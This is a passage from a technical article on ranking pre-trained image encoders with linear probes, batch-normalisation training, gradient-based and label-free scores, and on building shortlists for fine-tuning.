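Ren and colleagues object that the theory assumes nearly ideal features. If the features suit the task badly, they need to change, and a fully trained output layer leaves too little error to change them. Ren and colleagues varied how long they trained the output layer before fine-tuning a ResNet-50. The table gives test accuracy on Flowers:

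| Pre-training | No probing first | 200 passes | Best length on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, on ImageNet | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet labels | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 labels | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |

Probing for 200 passes raised the MoCo encoder's score by 8 points and lowered the CIFAR-10 encoder's by 17. The gap between encoders also depends on the output layer that fine-tuning starts from. The encoder trained on ImageNet labels leads MoCo by 14.3 points when that layer is random, but by only 5.5 when each encoder gets its best length of probing.

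In language models the gains are smaller. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight language-understanding tasks. Probing before fine-tuning helped on five, hurt slightly on two and made no difference on one. The largest gain was 3.2 points, on a task with only 225 training examples. They also trained on Amazon reviews and tested on three other sentiment datasets. The plain probe did worst on all three, unlike in Kumar and colleagues' image experiments. On SST-5, for example, it scored 56.8%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.8% for probing before fine-tuning. The probe was already 5.6 points behind fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, so RoBERTa's frozen features probably weren't good enough for the theorem to apply.

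Probing before fine-tuning looks less promising for newer image encoders. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025), which tests OpenCLIP and DINOv2, reports that with little target data, fine-tuning the full model often lowers performance notably, even after probing first. The method is still a standard baseline. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions about images, includes it alongside methods that average the old and new weights or limit how far the weights can move.

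### Before concluding that the probe failed

An encoder that scores much lower after fine-tuning than with a linear probe, on the same kind of test data, is worth checking first, because the drop suggests a problem with the fine-tuning recipe. Fine-tuning could have matched the probe by training only the output layer and leaving the encoder unchanged. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment on sketches, the probe reached 89.4% on new sketches, while fine-tuning reached only 84.5%. Starting fine-tuning from the probe's output layer raised its score to 91.6%.

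A fair comparison searches the same range of fine-tuning settings for every encoder instead of fixing one setting for all of them. CLIP's best learning rate was about 50 times below the common one, so the search should cover a range wide enough that the best rate does not lie at its edge. Training should run until validation accuracy stops improving. On small datasets, batch normalisation before the output layer is worth trying, as are both a fresh output layer and one taken from the probe. These options should be chosen separately for each encoder using validation images.

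The probe and the fine-tuned network also need to be tested on the same images. If those images come from a different distribution than the training data, they should not be used to choose the settings, and scores on them should be reported separately from scores on ordinary test images. Otherwise the effect of the new images looks like a difference between probing and fine-tuning.

Repeated runs matter more for fine-tuning than for the probe. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned one encoder, EVA, on 1% of the ImageNet labels three times and got 41.1%, 46.7% and 46.7%, while three ImageNet probes of SimCLR differed by only 0.05 points. A report that fine-tuning reverses the probe's ranking should therefore give the spread over several runs, along with the settings searched, the settings chosen for each encoder, the number of steps and how the output layer was initialized. If the encoders' order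 changes under a second reasonable recipe, as it did for CLIP and MAE, the reversal is not yet evidence against the probe.

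## Choosing between a probe and other quick tests

Ranking encoders by fine-tuned accuracy can take dozens of training runs per candidate, so researchers have proposed several quick tests besides the linear probe to predict that accuracy. One trains slightly more of the network, another estimates how easily fine-tuning would fit the labels, and a third uses no labels. Each has less evidence behind it than the probe does, so these tests are safer for narrowing the list of candidates than for choosing the best one.

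### Training the batch-normalisation layers

In a ResNet, a batch normalisation layer follows each convolution. For an input $u$ in one channel, it computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned numbers. The test trains these layers together with the classifier and keeps the convolutions frozen.

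Changing the shift alone can make classes linearly separable. In the four-point example, suppose two channels carry $a+b$ and $-a-b$. The network adds the same shift $\beta$ to both and then replaces negative values with zero, as ResNets do:

| Point $(a,b)$ | Label | Channels when $\beta=2$ | Channels when $\beta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
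| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |

A shift of 2 leaves no negative values, so both channels are linear in $a$ and $b$, and a linear rule can classify at most three of the four points correctly. With a shift of 0, the channels add up to 2 when the label is 1 and to 0 when it is −1, so a linear rule can classify all four correctly.

The method comes from *Improved transferability of self-supervised learning models through batch normalization finetuning*, by García-Martín, Carballeira and colleagues. In a ResNet-50, it trains the probe and only 0.16% of the model's own parameters. They report that its accuracy is higher than the probe's, with many labels or few, and correlates more strongly with fine-tuned accuracy than the probe's does.

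On MHIST, a set of pathology images, the method reached 88.0% with MoCo v2, 84.0% with Barlow Twins (another method that trains on altered views) and 83.2% with SwAV. Marks and colleagues' scaled ImageNet probes ranked these three pre-training methods in the opposite order. A ranking of three would be reversed by chance one time in six, so this is only a hint that the ImageNet ranking would mislead someone working on pathology.

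Training only the batch-normalisation layers of a ResNet gives fairly high accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even when every other weight is random. When these layers are trained in a pre-trained model, the score therefore depends less on pre-training, and more on what the layers learn from the labels, than a probe's score does. This matters for studying pre-training, but not much for predicting fine-tuned performance, because a model learns even more from the labels during fine-tuning.

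The method saves much less compute than 0.16% suggests. The features change at every step, so they can't be computed once and stored, and the gradient still has to travel back through the whole network to reach the earliest layers. Each step skips little more than computing the gradients for the convolutional weights, roughly a third of the work. In *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021) updated only the batch-normalisation statistics of a contrastive encoder. This involved 0.35% as many parameters as supervised training but was only 4.4 times faster.

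Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation instead. It also has a scale and a shift, so a similar test is possible, but the ResNet-50 result doesn't show how well that test would work.

### Scores from a linearised network

Deshpande and colleagues derived two scores from the first-order approximation of fine-tuning. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y_i$ of 1 and −1, and let $\delta$ be the list of labels minus the network's initial scores. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score for image $i$ with respect to the weights, and let $\Theta_{ij} = g_i\cdot g_j$. Early in training, the squared loss after time $t$ is approximately

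$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - c\,t\,\delta^\top\Theta\,\delta,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the learning rate. The larger $\delta^\top\Theta\,\delta$ is, the faster the loss falls. Deshpande and colleagues argue that networks that learn faster in this sense also tend to generalise better, although they say that the error bound behind this argument may not hold for real networks.

Replacing $\delta$ with the labels gives the label-gradient score. Replacing the gradients with the frozen features $z_i$ gives the label-feature score:

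$$S_{LG}=\sum_{i,j}y_iy_j\,g_i\cdot g_j,\qquad S_{LF}=\sum_{i,j}y_iy_j\,z_i\cdot z_j.$$

Both are high when images with the same label have similar vectors and images with different labels don't.

In the earlier example, two encoders had the same frozen features, $a$ and $b$, but only one could learn the product $ab$ through fine-tuning. The label-feature score is 0 for both. If the output layer starts with a weight of 1 on the second feature, the encoder weight adds 16 to the label-gradient score for the encoder that can learn $ab$ and 0 to the score for the other. The label-gradient score can therefore detect a difference that no test of the frozen features could.

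For more than two classes, Deshpande and colleagues set $K_{ij}$ to 1 if images $i$ and $j$ share a label and to −1 otherwise. The score is then the Pearson correlation between the entries of $\Theta$ and those of $K$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}(\Theta_{ij}-\bar\Theta)(K_{ij}-\bar K)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\Theta_{ij}-\bar\Theta)^2\,\sum_{i,j}(K_{ij}-\bar K)^2}}.$$

This prevents a network from scoring well just because its gradients are large. The label-feature version uses $z_i\cdot z_j$ in place of $\Theta_{ij}$.

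They tested the scores on 30 networks, all ResNet-101s or DenseNet-169s that had learned from labels. The networks came from eight source datasets, including aerial photographs, food, logos and landmarks. The scores used at most 25 images per class from each target task. The comparison also included LEEP, which checks how well the source classes a network predicts for the target images can predict their target labels. The table gives average compute with the full training sets, as a multiple of the cost of fine-tuning one ResNet-101 from ImageNet:

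| Method | Scoring all 30 | Fine-tuning its top three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | 0.02 | 5.01 | 5.03 |
| Label-feature score | 0.41 | 5.15 | 5.56 |
| Label-gradient score | 8.65 | 3.89 | 12.54 |
| Fine-tuning all 30 | – | – | 48.17 |

Trying the 30 networks in the order ranked by any of the three scores reached the best one in fewer than seven tries on average, compared with 15.5 in random order. The label-feature score had the highest Spearman correlation with fine-tuned accuracy of all the methods tested. The label-gradient score is closer to the theory and took 21 times as much compute, but it did no better. To save time, Deshpande and colleagues used the gradients of only the last convolutional layer and compressed them to 10,000 numbers, which may have discarded the information that distinguishes gradients from features.

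The comparison didn't include a linear probe, so it doesn't show that the label-feature score beats one. With two equally common classes, $S_{LF}$ is proportional to the squared distance between the class means. It uses the same features as a probe but has no learned weights to discount the irrelevant ones. All 30 networks had learned from labels, so the test leaves out comparisons such as MAE against MoCo v3, where probes fail most clearly.

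Quick scores may also work less well outside ordinary photographs. Juodelyte tested existing scores for choosing source data for medical image classification, found that they performed poorly, and proposed a new score that combines feature quality with gradient information.

### Scores that need no labels

Another group of scores measures how widely an encoder's outputs spread. Pre-training can fail by collapse, where the encoder gives nearly the same vector to every image or uses only a few directions of the feature space. RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates how many directions the encoder really uses. It puts the vectors of many images into a matrix, computes the singular values $\sigma_i$, divides each by their total to get $p_i$, and calculates

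$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give a score of 4. If one value makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score is about 2.6.

A high score doesn't mean that the directions are useful, since random noise also spreads widely. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix can also change RankMe a lot, even though it leaves the best linear rule's accuracy unchanged. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR*, try to count only informative directions. They treat each photograph as its own class, with altered copies of it as the members. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the photographs' average vectors, and $\Sigma_w$ the average covariance of the copies around their own photograph's average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR applies RankMe's formula to the eigenvalues of

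$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

The score gives more weight to directions that separate different photographs than to those that vary mostly among copies of the same photograph. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix doesn't change the score, apart from the effect of the small constant.

Thilak and colleagues trained many versions of I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden parts of an image, and tested how closely three scores ranked them in the same order as linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. When they varied one setting at a time, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.58 for RankMe, 0.75 for RankMe computed on altered images, and 0.82 for LiDAR. When they varied all the settings at random, the values were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.84 respectively, so RankMe on altered images did better than LiDAR. Choosing a learning rate by the original RankMe gave a probe accuracy of 56.8%, compared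 with 70.6% for the best version in the study.

The decay exponent $\alpha$ from Agrawal and colleagues is supposed to be best near 1. Across layers of nine networks where $\alpha$ was above 1, it had a correlation of −0.92 with linear-classifier accuracy on STL10, an object-recognition dataset. But this comparison mixes early and late layers, and accuracy rises with depth anyway. The deepest layers all had exponents close to 1, so $\alpha$ may be of little use for choosing among finished encoders.

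Both studies judge these scores mainly by how well they predict the accuracy of a classifier on frozen features, usually a linear one. A good prediction of probe accuracy needn't be a good prediction of fine-tuned accuracy. If a score has a correlation of $r_1$ with probe accuracy, and probe accuracy has a correlation of $r_2$ with fine-tuned accuracy, the score's own correlation with fine-tuned accuracy can lie anywhere within

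$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

Across the 19 MAE settings, the correlation between probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy ($r_2$) was 0.50. A label-free score whose correlation with probe accuracy ($r_1$) is 0.8 could then have a correlation with fine-tuned accuracy anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92.

Label-free scores are most useful to people who are pre-training an encoder and have no labels yet. They can help detect collapse or decide when to stop training. Someone with labels for the target task has little reason to use them instead of a probe.

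### A procedure for choosing an encoder

If the encoder will stay frozen and feed a linear classifier, a target probe is enough, because it measures the finished system. If the encoder will be fine-tuned, the probe should only produce a shortlist:

1. Probe every candidate on the target task, using stored features and the same procedure for all.
2. Group the candidates by what they learned to predict, their architecture, and regularisation such as label smoothing. Probe scores are most comparable within a group.
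3. Keep the leading candidates overall and the best one from each group, even if it is far behind.
4. Fine-tune the shortlist briefly, with several learning rates for each encoder.
5. Fine-tune the best one or two in full, and choose between them on validation images.

How many candidates to keep depends on how much their gains from fine-tuning differ. Let the probe's first choice have probe accuracy $p_1$ and gain $g_1$. If a candidate left off the shortlist has probe accuracy $p_i$ and gain $g_i$, it can beat the first choice by

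$$(g_i-g_1)-(p_1-p_i).$$

The loss from leaving it out can't be larger than this, provided the first choice is on the shortlist. Results for similar encoders give a rough estimate of $g_i-g_1$. Fine-tuning on ImageNet added 2.7 to 6.3 points for the six CLIP encoders compared earlier, so a candidate more than about four points behind on the probe was unlikely to win. For the five ViT-B encoders with different pre-training methods, it added 5.3 to 32.3 points. When gains vary that much, a fixed cut-off would keep almost every candidate, so each group should have its own place on the shortlist.

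A brief run can use fewer labels or fewer passes over the data. On Pets, a tenth of the labels would leave only about ten photographs per breed, so fewer passes would be better. Batch normalisation before the output layer is worth trying in these short runs.

### An invented example with ten candidates

Suppose a probe costs 1 unit of compute and fine-tuning costs 100. All the accuracies in this table are invented:

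| Candidate | Pre-training | Probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Contrastive | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| B | Contrastive | 85.2 | 89.9 |
| C | Contrastive | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| D | Contrastive | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| E | Contrastive | 81.0 | 87.2 |
| F | Contrastive | 79.4 | 86.0 |
| G | Masked | 76.8 | 91.0 |
| H | Masked | 74.0 | 90.2 |
| I | Contrastive | 73.1 | 80.0 |
| J | Masked | 69.5 | 88.1 |

The user sees only the probe scores at first. These are the costs and results of four plans:

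| Plan | Compute | Best fine-tuned accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe all ten, fine-tune A | 110 | 89.5 | 1.5 |
| Probe all ten, fine-tune A, B and C | 310 | 89.9 | 1.1 |
| Probe all ten, fine-tune A, B and G | 310 | 91.0 | 0 |
| Fine-tune all ten | 1,000 | 91.0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning the top three models by probe accuracy instead of only the top one nearly triples the compute but recovers only 0.4 points, because all three are contrastive. Replacing one of the three with the best masked encoder finds the model that performs best after fine-tuning, using the same compute.

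The user can't know these losses in advance but can limit them. If the contrastive encoders' gains differ by at most 4 points, a user who shortlists only A could lose up to 3.2 points by leaving out B. If the shortlist is A, B and C, the best contrastive encoder left out is D, which could beat the best of the three by at most 0.5 points. If a masked encoder might gain up to 20 points more than A, the user could lose up to 10.8 points by leaving out G.

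### Real costs and real shortlists

Marks and colleagues estimated these costs for their tests on ImageNet, in GPU hours:

| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 1% of the labels | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 10% of the labels | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Linear probe, 100 passes | 36 | 70 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 passes | 94 | 184 |

Full fine-tuning took only 2.6 times as much compute as their linear probe, and the probe took more than ten times as much as fine-tuning on a tenth of the labels. The example's ratio of 1 to 100 is realistic only if the features are stored. The probe would then need about as much compute as the nearest-neighbour test, which for the ViT-B took about 1/140 as much as full fine-tuning.

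Running this kind of probe on ten ViT-B encoders and then fine-tuning three of them would take 1,252 GPU hours, or about 565 with stored features. Fine-tuning all ten in full would take 1,840, but fine-tuning them on a tenth of the labels and then the best one in full would take only 249. With so few candidates, it may therefore be better to skip the probe and fine-tune them all briefly. The probe saves more when there are hundreds of candidates, or when each needs a search over many fine-tuning settings.

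Marks and colleagues' published accuracies also show how well a shortlist would have worked with their 26 encoders. The table uses their scaled target probes and gives fine-tuned accuracies:

| Dataset | Probe's first choice | Best of the probe's top three | Best of all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 88.3 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
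| Objects in scenes (Pascal VOC) | 91.9 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-D) | 75.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 |

Fine-tuning three encoders instead of one reduces the average loss from 1.3 points to 0.2. Most of the improvement comes from CIFAR-100, where the probe accuracies of the top four encoders differ by only 0.3 points but their fine-tuned accuracies differ by 4. (Two encoders tie for third place there, and the table counts the one with the lower fine-tuned accuracy.)

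On CUB, the best fine-tuned encoder is BEiT v2, which ties for tenth place on the probe, 26.3 points behind the leader. Requiring at least one masked encoder on the shortlist wouldn't have added it, because MILAN, another masked encoder, is already in the top three. However, BEiT v2 had the highest accuracy of all 26 encoders when Marks and colleagues fine-tuned them on a tenth of the ImageNet labels. Adding the encoder that does best on that test to the top three would have removed the remaining loss on all five datasets. This rule fits results that were already known, so it may do less well on new encoders, but it adds only one encoder to the shortlist.

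### Checklist for a published probe ranking

- Find out whether the probe used ImageNet's labels or the target task's own.
- Check that one group ran every probe with the same image size, layer, feature scaling and search over penalties.
- Compare the number of labels with the number you will have.
- Look up what each encoder learned to predict. If only some learned to predict pixels, the ranking probably understates them.
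- Look for differences in architecture, label smoothing and dropout, especially if the target task needs finer distinctions than the source classes.
- Treat gaps smaller than the sampling error as ties.
- Ask whether any encoder saw the test images during pre-training, particularly with labels or captions.
- If the paper reports a high correlation with fine-tuned accuracy, check whether a few very weak models produce it and whether model size alone would do as well. Also look for the accuracy lost by taking the probe's first choice.
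- If the paper reports a low correlation, check how widely its authors searched the fine-tuning settings for each encoder.
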